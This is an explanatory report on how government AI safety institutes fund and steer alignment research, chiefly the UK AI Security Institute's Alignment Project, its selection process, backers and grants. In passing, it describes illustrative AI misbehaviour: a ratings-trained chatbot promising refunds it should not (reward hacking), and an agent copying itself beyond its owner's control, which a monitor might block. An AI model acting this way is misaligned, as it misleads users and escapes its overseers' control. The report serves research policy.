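# How state-funded institutes direct technical AI safety research

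## What state-funded AI safety institutes are and what they can direct

A state-funded AI safety institute is a public body, paid for mainly by a government, that studies and tests advanced AI or funds research on its safety. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened what it called the first one in November 2023. At least nine other governments, counting the European Union as one, now have an institute or something close to it. Most of these bodies have no legal power over the companies whose products they examine. But they have some money and scientists, and some get early access to AI models that most outside researchers never see. They can use these resources to influence what researchers in the field work on.

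### Alignment, frontier models and evaluation

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems reliable, secure and controllable. Policy work and campaigning are separate, though the same people sometimes do both kinds of work. Alignment is the part of technical safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They have the system attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If a behaviour scores well but isn't what the developers intended, training still makes it more likely.

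Suppose a phone company trains a customer-service chatbot on the star ratings that customers leave after a chat. The company wants the chatbot to solve customers' problems, but customers also give five stars when it promises a refund they are not owed, or says an engineer is coming tomorrow when nobody has booked one. Training on the ratings reinforces those answers too, so the finished chatbot earns very high ratings but is misaligned with what the company wants. The harm in this case is some angry customers the following week. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap between measure and goal in systems that work unsupervised for days, with access to other computers, on tasks their overseers cannot easily check.

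A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, uses a somewhat wider definition that also includes specialised models and the systems built on them. It sets no threshold for model size or computing power, because the frontier moves as the technology advances. Institutes therefore have to keep testing new models, since a model tested last year is probably no longer at the frontier.

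An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers pick an ability that worries them, write tasks that call on it, run the model on those tasks (often with tools such as a web browser attached) and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), listed four areas for early testing:

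- abilities that would help someone misuse a model, for instance to mount cyberattacks or acquire weapons
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a model's own safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without permission

The AI Security Institute recently tested the cyber skills of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. They performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. A ministry planning its cyber defences can learn from this that it now has less time between when a company first builds an ability and when everyone can use it.

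Evaluations are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. A low score may only mean that the testers did not find the right instructions or tools. DSIT acknowledged this at the start. It named evaluators' underestimation of a model's abilities as a research problem, and said that the institute would not designate any system as "safe".

### Why most institutes cannot give orders

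The same founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies share information with it voluntarily. Its access to models is also voluntary, meaning that companies agree to testing that no law requires. Even so, UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026.

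But companies cooperate only by agreement. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told AI companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", and promised to legislate where necessary, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Until Parliament passes such a law, his statement is only a request. President Trump similarly asked leading companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

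The clear exception is the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, argued that the office is not really a safety institute, partly because it was slow to start. UK AISI published a progress report 81 days after it began, while the EU office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit after 104. CFG also thought that an enforcer would struggle to win companies' trust. The first complaint is dated because it concerns hiring in one early summer. The second is more serious, but enforcement powers also help the office, because a company cannot walk away from a statute as it can from a voluntary agreement.

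Where access is voluntary, an institute has to give AI companies a reason to work with it. Some companies told CFG that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the incentives and helps explain why institutes put so much effort into recruiting.

### The main bodies and their hosts

The table below lists the main institutes. The budget figures for Canada, the EU and Singapore come from CFG and date from 2024 or earlier; the British and American figures are current. Except for the British and American institutes, the host listed is the one at founding. A dash marks an entry left open, not zero or "no".

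| Body | Founded | Host | Budget and staff | Research grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (DSIT until 2026) | £60m planned for 2026/27; over 100 technical staff | Yes |
| US CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026) | Announced November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce Department | $10m a year; staff – | – |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m over five years; staff – | Yes |
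| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m to set up; staff – | – |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | – |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2022, as the Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50m to set up; staff – | – |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | – |
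| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | – |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and IT | – | – |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (nearest equivalent) | February 2025 | Network of existing institutes and universities | – | – |

UK AISI's host is now the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, though official sources disagree. The institute began as a directorate of DSIT, a section of the ministry with no separate legal existence. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke DSIT up, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute "will move" to the Cabinet Office. A minister, Ruth Anderson, told the House of Lords that it would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister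 and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. The two statements are compatible, because that office houses both No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions. The institute's own website still named DSIT as its parent in October, but it is almost certainly out of date. The Cabinet Office had announced the institute's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

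The move did not change the institute's legal form. It is still a directorate, so ministers can rename it, move it or give it new work by announcement. Some British research funders, including UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science, have more independence. They work at arm's length, meaning that ministers fund them but do not make their individual decisions.

US CAISI also has no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved by a House committee in June 2026, that would establish the centre in statute and authorise its funding. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the centre's director resigned the following month and that Arvind Raman, the head of its parent institute, took over as acting director. According to ABC News, by November the centre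 was still formally part of the Commerce Department, but its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, so it may no longer answer to the department that houses it.

The UK's institute has a much larger yearly budget than its American counterpart. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which is consistent with the Associated Press's estimate that the American centre has about an eighth of the British institute's budget. CFG compared £100 million for the UK with $10 million for the US, but the first figure is an initial investment and the second is for a single year. Canada's allocation averages C$10 million a year.

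DSIT described a flat £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations, though it buys a little less each year as prices rise. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years the money covers. Spreading it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 would raise the annual budget to £100 million, but that is an illustration, not a published plan.

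### Four ways to direct research

An institute that cannot give researchers orders can still change what they work on. It can fund outside research, do its own, choose which problems count as important, and offer access to models, computing power or data.

Paying outsiders is the most visible of these. The UK's AI Security Institute says its grant funding exceeds £15 million. Its best-known scheme is the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research launched in July 2025. A grant directs research only to the extent that the work would not have happened without it, a property economists call additionality. The institute's founding paper committed it to concentrating on research that universities and companies could not or did not take forward. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because every applicant has a reason to describe their topic as neglected.

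Doing the research in-house avoids that difficulty. An institute can assign people to a problem, provided it can hire them, and UK AISI's technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In-house work can also spread through tools such as Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI gives away. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point, though it is UK AISI's parent department and not an independent judge. Still, a laboratory that adopts another organisation's testing software tends to adopt some of its ideas about what makes a good test, so an institute can influence outside research this way without a grant agreement.

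An institute can influence which problems researchers work on at almost no expense by publishing a research agenda or a list of priorities, because people who want its money, jobs or attention adjust to match. A name change can also signal priorities. When the UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, the minister responsible, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This sort of influence depends on people reading what an institute publishes. US CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, so researchers cannot easily take direction from that work.

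Access is probably the hardest of the four for anyone else to copy. UK AISI tests leading systems before their public release, while a university team with a large grant still cannot study an unreleased model unless the company that built it agrees. States can also offer other scarce resources, including public computing power such as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in Bristol in July 2025. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The state owns the computers and the secrets, but the models belong to the companies, so an institute can offer access to the models only on terms that the companies accept.

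### Other funders of the field

AI safety research already had other funders when state institutes were founded. AI companies pay for safety research on their own models, and in 2023 DSIT found that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. Philanthropic foundations supported alignment research before governments took an interest, and still do. General science agencies have far larger budgets than any institute but spend mostly on other things. UKRI's planned budget for 2026/27 is £9.22 billion, about 150 times that of UK AISI, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk science, has £220 million. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, an average of £400 million a year, but this covers AI in general and its uses, and safety is only one concern among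 many. An institute's grants are small by comparison, so their value depends largely on whether they support work that other funders would have left undone.

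## How the UK Alignment Project chose and funded research

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million to pay for alignment research at universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The institute promised a second round for that summer, but by August it thought a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

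### Who led the fund and who paid

UK AISI led the programme, and its alignment team ran it. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist at the time, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

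Spending figures support his point about resources. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. The new fund's £15 million was worth about $20 million, though it had to cover projects lasting up to two years. The fund was much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also joined the Alignment Project.

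Nine partners backed the fund at launch. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic partner, wrote that the project was seeking more supporters from any sector. Six more partners had joined by February 2026, when the fund's total reached £27 million. The table groups all sixteen backers, including UK AISI, by type. A dash marks an entry left open.

| Type of backer | Backers | Published amounts | Share of £27m |
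|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and their partners | UK AISI, UKRI, ARIA, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Australian AI Safety Institute | C$1m from Canada (about £0.55m) | Canada 2%; others – |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | £5.6m from OpenAI; up to £5m in computing credits from AWS | OpenAI 21%; AWS up to 19%, if the total includes credits; others – |
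| Foundations and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | – | – |

A government institute ran the fund, but the amounts in the table do not show that governments paid for most of it. UK AISI's award announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, gives an amount for only one partner, OpenAI. Canada's contribution went through CIFAR, a research charity, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. If the £27 million includes the AWS credits, OpenAI and AWS together supplied up to 39% of it. The rest came from public bodies, foundations, investors, Anthropic and Microsoft, in unknown proportions.

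### What applicants had to propose

The UK government's official funding call, *The Alignment Project*, asked two broad questions. The first was how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to. The second was how to design systems that don't try in the first place. For example, if an AI agent could gain something by copying itself to a server outside its owner's control, research on the first question might produce a monitor that blocks the copy, while research on the second might produce an agent that never attempts one.

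A longer list of research problems lay behind these questions. The Alignment Project introduced the list by saying that it had deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". This was a sensible way to look for research that would not have happened without its funding.

Almost any kind of organisation could apply. Academic and non-profit applicants could receive grants, while companies could receive investment from private backers in return for shares. A team could consist of one or two people, and independent researchers could ask for a host organisation to manage the money. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host, so most PhD students could join a bid but not lead it.

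The call also welcomed people who were just beginning to explore alignment. But when career changers asked about their chances, UK AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that approval was less likely without relevant expertise and evidence of having delivered work in the field. The institute probably had in mind established researchers from other disciplines, such as an economist with many publications but none on AI.

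Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million. They covered all eligible costs, including salaries, software licences, travel and a share of overheads. Applicants could propose policy or governance research if it fitted the priorities, but could not spend the money on lobbying. The usual length was six to 24 months, with one year as the default. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, which is very little time for a university to hire someone and get results.

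### How UK AISI judged the bids

UK AISI's *How to apply* and the clarification document describe the selection process in four steps:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest by 10 September 2025. The institute checked that they were eligible and looked for signs of fraud or financial trouble.
2. Research sponsors, whom the institute assigned by subject, assessed the eligible bids for quality and helped to produce a shortlist.
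3. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on a full application.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. Each funder could also score bids by its own criteria.

Reviewers judged each proposal on five criteria: whether it was relevant, feasible and innovative, whether anybody could act on its results, and whether the team was likely to deliver. A proposal had to meet all five, so a very original idea would fail without a realistic plan for carrying it out in the time available.

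UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, and funded 60. Most applications were therefore rejected at the sponsors' stage, before the panel saw them. Sponsors then advised the shortlisted applicants on scope, methods, risks and budgets, and helped them sharpen their "theory of change", meaning their account of how the research would make AI safer. For example, a sponsor might help a mathematician new to the subject plan how to test a theorem on a language model.

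UK AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called advocacy bias, since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. The rule is a good one, but it separates the panel only from the sponsors, not from the whole institute. UK AISI also wrote the priorities, assigned the first quality reviewers, and helped revise the remaining proposals. This gave it far more influence over the research than its share of the money would suggest.

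The other backers benefited because they did not have to find and screen applicants themselves. Canada, for instance, supported four projects, all at Canadian universities. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly describes its contribution as money for projects that experts had already vetted. OpenAI added that it had not influenced the selection process.

### Who advised

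Seven outside experts guide the programme's direction and research focus, according to UK AISI. Two have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley. The others are:

- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board
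- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research
- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
- Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science at New York University

Lincoln and Goldwasser both praised the programme's interest in provable guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs that a system will behave safely if certain assumptions hold. Many of the grants also funded theoretical work, but this may not have been because of the advisers, since UK AISI's alignment team had similar interests.

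Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. Under the published procedure, the advisers have no part in scoring bids, and UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the quality review onwards. An adviser can still affect funding indirectly by influencing which topics count as relevant.

### The funding gap and the final awards

UK AISI had planned to tell applicants the results by 19 November 2025. On 27 November, Irving (2025) was still looking for money. He wrote on Bluesky that the team had reviewed the applications and found about 100 "very promising" ones, which left a funding gap of £13 to £17 million.

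The awards came in February 2026, together with £12 million in new money. If all of that money went towards the gap, it filled 71% to 92% of it, leaving £1 million to £5 million. This estimate is probably optimistic because some of the £12 million may be computing credits or money that a backer had reserved for certain kinds of project.

The shortfall was larger when counted in projects. Irving's figure of about 100 promising bids is close to the size of the shortlist, which had 101 bids, and 41 of those received no funding. Some may have failed the panel's review and others may have lacked a willing funder, but the announcements do not include the number in each group.

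OpenAI's £5.6 million was almost half of the new money. At the fund's average cost per project, it would pay for about 12 projects. There is a fairly strong case that it supported research that would not otherwise have been funded, because reviewers had already assessed the bids when the fund was short of money to support them. The case is weaker if other backers would have provided the money or if the applicants had other offers.

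The main figures for the round are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800, from 42 countries |
| Shortlisted | 101 (about 12.6%) |
| Funded | 60, in 8 countries |
| Overall success rate | Just under 7.5% |
| Average support per project | £450,000 |
| Average if the total includes £5m of computing credits | About £367,000 in cash |

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the number of countries with winning projects. The averages are the fund divided by 60, and individual awards vary a great deal. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Canada's four projects each receive C$165,000 for one year, which is roughly £90,000, or a fifth of the average. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, so Canada's C$1 million pledge could also cover a second year for two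 of the four.

The funded projects also look more expensive than the shortlist average. Adding the funding gap Irving described to the original £15 million implies that the shortlist of about 100 projects would cost £28 to £32 million, or roughly £300,000 each. Computing credits may explain some of the difference, but even the lower cash average for funded projects is above that figure. The panel may have preferred larger projects, or budgets may have grown after November.

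In June 2026, some of the people who had run the fund gave a higher total. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and several colleagues left UK AISI to start, referred to "the £30m Alignment Project" in its founding announcement without explaining the figure. It was most likely rounded up, since UK AISI's site still gave the total as "over £27 million" in August.

### What winners received and what they owed

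Grantees could get computing power as well as cash. The largest alignment experiments involve training big models or running them repeatedly, which few university departments can afford. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits across the programme, and Transformer reported that Anthropic would also provide computing resources. Projects with special security needs could ask for dedicated hardware.

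UK AISI's scientists also mentor grant recipients. An economist with a grant can ask an alignment specialist whether a simplified model still resembles the way companies train AI, which may prevent a year of irrelevant work. Regular contact, which typically includes a monthly call with the research sponsor, also gives the institute some influence over a project after the award.

The third kind of support at launch was venture capital, which private investors would provide to companies working on alignment products in return for shares. In its February announcement, the government mentioned mentoring instead, though the programme's site still offered venture capital in August.

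The grant conditions are fairly strict. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported progress against agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A two-person non-profit may struggle to cover a month's salaries before it is paid, which a large university can do easily. If the grantee cannot finish the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. If the researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

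At the end of a project, the grantee submits a report on the findings, the outputs and their impact, and the Alignment Project team checks whether the project met its agreed goals. Outputs can include papers, code, simulations, experiments and prototypes. Grantees own any intellectual property they create but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it.

Publication rules depend on the funder and the project. UK AISI advised applicants to check with their funder for any requirements before releasing results, and warned that investors might have concerns about commercial information. This is a weakness in a programme meant to build a research field, because other researchers can't use results that aren't shared with them.

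### What the projects study

UK AISI described three projects in detail when it announced the awards. It chose them to show the range of the portfolio, so they may not be typical.

LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to help people understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. One part of the project tracks where web text comes from and how far to trust it. A sales page would count as evidence that a seller made a claim, not that the claim is true. This may also make the model less likely to pick up bad habits from the people who wrote the text. Another part pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system with few aims has less reason to deceive anyone.

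Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism design, the study of which rules lead self-interested people to a good result. Auctions are the standard example. They and their colleagues are asking how similar rules could keep AI systems useful and under control. They are modelling how a system's behaviour changes as it adapts to its users' preferences, and what trade-offs this creates.

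They are also studying memory. Developers can make an AI system forget something, which nobody can reliably do with a person. For instance, a company could let another firm's AI agent inspect its confidential accounts during a negotiation, then have the agent forget what it saw if the deal fell through. Rules that depend on forgetting could therefore work for AI systems where they would fail for human negotiators.

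At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can produce equally good scores, and with current optimisers it is hard to predict which one the model will end up with. The phone company's chatbot might learn to promise refunds because that is simpler to learn than solving problems. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether researchers can use this predictability to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

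One of the Canadian grants funds a statistical project by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, who wants to measure failures so rare that ordinary testing would miss them. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in every million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of catching this. If testers see no failures in those 10,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 3,300. A service with a million conversations a day could still have about 300 failures daily. Jiang plans to apply existing methods for estimating rare events to language models.

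Other grantees are working on the theory of misalignment. Ben Van Roy of Stanford is developing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. His colleague John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

### Results by late 2026

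Most of the projects are too new to judge. UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026 and projects last a year by default, so many final reports are not due until 2027.

Some papers have already appeared. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on a huge body of text and the final tuning of its behaviour. In alignment midtraining, developers use this stage to teach the model how it should behave, hoping that it will also behave that way in new situations.

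The paper illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a grant led to research that would not otherwise have happened. Coefficient Giving was already a major funder of alignment research, and in March OpenAI had published its own study of how far alignment midtraining generalises, so some of the work might have gone ahead without the UK's fund. But it is also useful for outside researchers to test a method that companies are developing for their own models, and public grants can help pay for that.

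### The missing second round

In February 2026, UK AISI and the government both said that a second round would open that summer. In March, UK AISI still expected applications to reopen in summer 2026, according to *Our priority research areas* on the programme's website.

By August, UK AISI had changed its message, writing in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run further academic grant programmes. It did not explain the change there. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) had announced in May that he was leaving for family reasons, but it did not mention the fund or its second round.

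The change affected researchers who had planned around a summer deadline. UK AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and resubmit them in a later round. About 740 bids had failed, including 41 that had been shortlisted. Most of those 41 had gone through weeks of revision with a sponsor.

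## Other ways states fund alignment and safety research

Researchers who did not receive Alignment Project funding could apply for other public money, some of it from UK AISI. Governments also pay for safety research through programmes run by a single director, through research charities, and through their ordinary science and defence agencies. These arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the problem, who chooses the researcher and who can stop the work.

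### Small open calls from UK AISI

UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, paid for research on how AI use affects hospitals, courts, workplaces and telephone networks. It had little to do with alignment. For example, a hospital might install a tool that reads scans correctly 98% of the time. If doctors gradually stop checking its answers, more patients may come to harm than before, and no test of the tool alone would reveal this.

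The UK government announced up to £8.5 million in grants for systemic AI safety research at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Computer Weekly reported. The UK AI Safety Institute said in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that it expected to make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite bids for larger projects. The first deadline was 26 November 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

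Two parts of UKRI ran the review of more than 300 applications. More than 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82, which were then assessed by an expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group. UK AISI then picked the 20 winners, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Outsiders therefore did most of the filtering, whereas in the Alignment Project the institute's own research sponsors did much of it.

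Each project received up to £200,000, so the 20 grants cost at most £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million. The government may have reserved the rest for the larger projects, but the institute's 2025 grants page lists the scheme as closed and mentions no second phase.

Most of the winners study AI in a particular setting. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre is studying AI in high-hazard workplaces, and a team at Ulster University is studying AI agents in judicial decision-making. Other projects are more technical. Adel Bibi and colleagues at Oxford are working on tests for agents that operate a computer directly, and a group at Imperial College London is designing a way to run AI models without exposing private data.

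The project closest to alignment is probably Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang's work at Oxford on what Chang, a philosopher, calls parity. Two options are on a par when neither is better but they are not equally good. Someone torn between careers in law and music would usually still be torn if the law firm added £1,000 to its offer. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made law the better choice. An AI system that gives every option a single score cannot represent parity, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. A system that could recognise a hard choice might refer it to a person.

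In March 2025 UK AISI opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profits in any country. It covered topics closer to the institute's own work, including cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research that would not otherwise happen, and could expect a decision about ten weeks after applying, which is quick for a public funder.

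The institute kept more control over the Challenge Fund. It set the priorities and made the funding decisions. It also used the same system of sponsors and monthly payments that the Alignment Project later used, so it could stop paying soon after a project went wrong. The grants page dates from the fund's first months and lists no awards, so there is less information about what the fund paid for than about what the systemic grants paid for.

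### ARIA's programme director

ARIA, an arm's-length body, gives its programme directors far more freedom. It looks for work that is unlikely to happen otherwise. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, who had already spent years developing the idea behind the programme.

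The idea is to replace trust in an AI system with a mathematical proof about what it will do. Engineers first write a formal model of whatever the AI will control, such as a power grid. They then write a specification, which might require the chance of a blackout to stay below a certain level. An AI system proposes a controller and a certificate, which is a mathematical argument that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program then checks the certificate.

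One kind of certificate gives every possible state of the grid a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 in any blackout. The AI has to prove that, from every state, the controller's next action does not raise the expected score. If this holds, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is no higher than the starting score, so a grid that starts at 0.001 has at most a one in a thousand chance.

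Finding such a score can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. Engineers can therefore use an untrusted AI system to search for one, because the checker will reject a bad answer. But the guarantee covers only the model. If the engineers left out ice storms, one could still cause a blackout even though the proof is valid.

Many of the teams work on the mathematics that this requires. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Mirco Giacobbe's group at Birmingham, which studies danger-score certificates, and Alessandro Abate's at Oxford, which is trying to certify AI agents. It also lists two independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, whom a conventional science funder might have found hard to support. On the applied side, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

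The plan has changed twice. ARIA originally meant to spend £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, on a single non-profit that would develop the specialised AI for this workflow. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It opened the final competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October (ARIA, 2025).

ARIA then abandoned the competition, a decision Dalrymple described in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model had been more capable than he had expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon do most of what the specialised AI was for. He told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select nobody. The officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved it. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

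The second change came in 2026, when ARIA cancelled the next phase of its work on physical systems such as energy grids and moved the money for applications towards cybersecurity. The original programme was meant to help persuade the world to use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only when it could prove its actions were safe. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not release high-risk models openly, and that events had disproved this. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it without a gatekeeper.

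Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software whose important security properties have machine-checked proofs. An earlier programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a good precedent by showing that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

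Under ARIA's current call, teams work in eight-week sprints while a separate partner tries to break what they build. ARIA reviews applications quarterly, and may fund none in a given quarter or close the call early.

ARIA was probably right to cancel the £18 million grant. Ammann points to a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. A funder with a fixed plan might have spent the money on specialised AI that was out of date by the time it arrived. But teams that had spent months on their proposals lost the chance to win the grant, and the decision took only a couple of conversations.

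The new programme is also less directly about making AI safe. A verified firewall protects a water company from an attacker with an AI model, but it does not stop the model from developing goals its makers did not intend. Ammann accepts that the programme still depends on alignment, because how much useful work AI systems can do on proofs depends partly on how reliable and steerable they are.

ARIA has since added a related programme, Scaling Trust, which has nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal securely with one another. Its theoretical work includes research on "self-proving" models, which produce a checkable proof with each answer, according to the programme's *Funded projects* page. The two programmes together have about four times as much money as the Alignment Project, although much of their money will go on general security and software tools.

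### Canada's research charity

Canada divides its institute's research between two organisations. The National Research Council, a government body, runs projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR, the research charity that also handled Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project, runs projects that academics propose themselves. CIFAR received C$27 million of the institute's C$50 million, according to its *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024).

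The academics' freedom has limits. In its call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), CIFAR expresses particular interest in the institute's priority areas, which include alignment and AI-generated content. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors also decided to address known and emerging risks before longer-term threats to human survival. When CIFAR announced the programme, it argued that doubts about safety were stopping many Canadian businesses from using AI. Research that addresses those doubts does not necessarily help with alignment, because a business may be worried about leaked customer data rather than about AI systems deceiving their overseers.

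By March 2026 CIFAR had announced 24 projects in four groups:

| Group | Projects | Amount per project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst Projects, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | C$1m |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | C$1.4m |
| Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 | C$660,000 |
| Second Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$140,000 over two years | Over C$1m |

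About 16 months after the institute opened, these awards added up to about C$4.1 million, or 15% of CIFAR's allocation. Most of the allocation had yet to reach research projects, though CIFAR has other costs and Brooks notes that the four alignment projects may get a second year.

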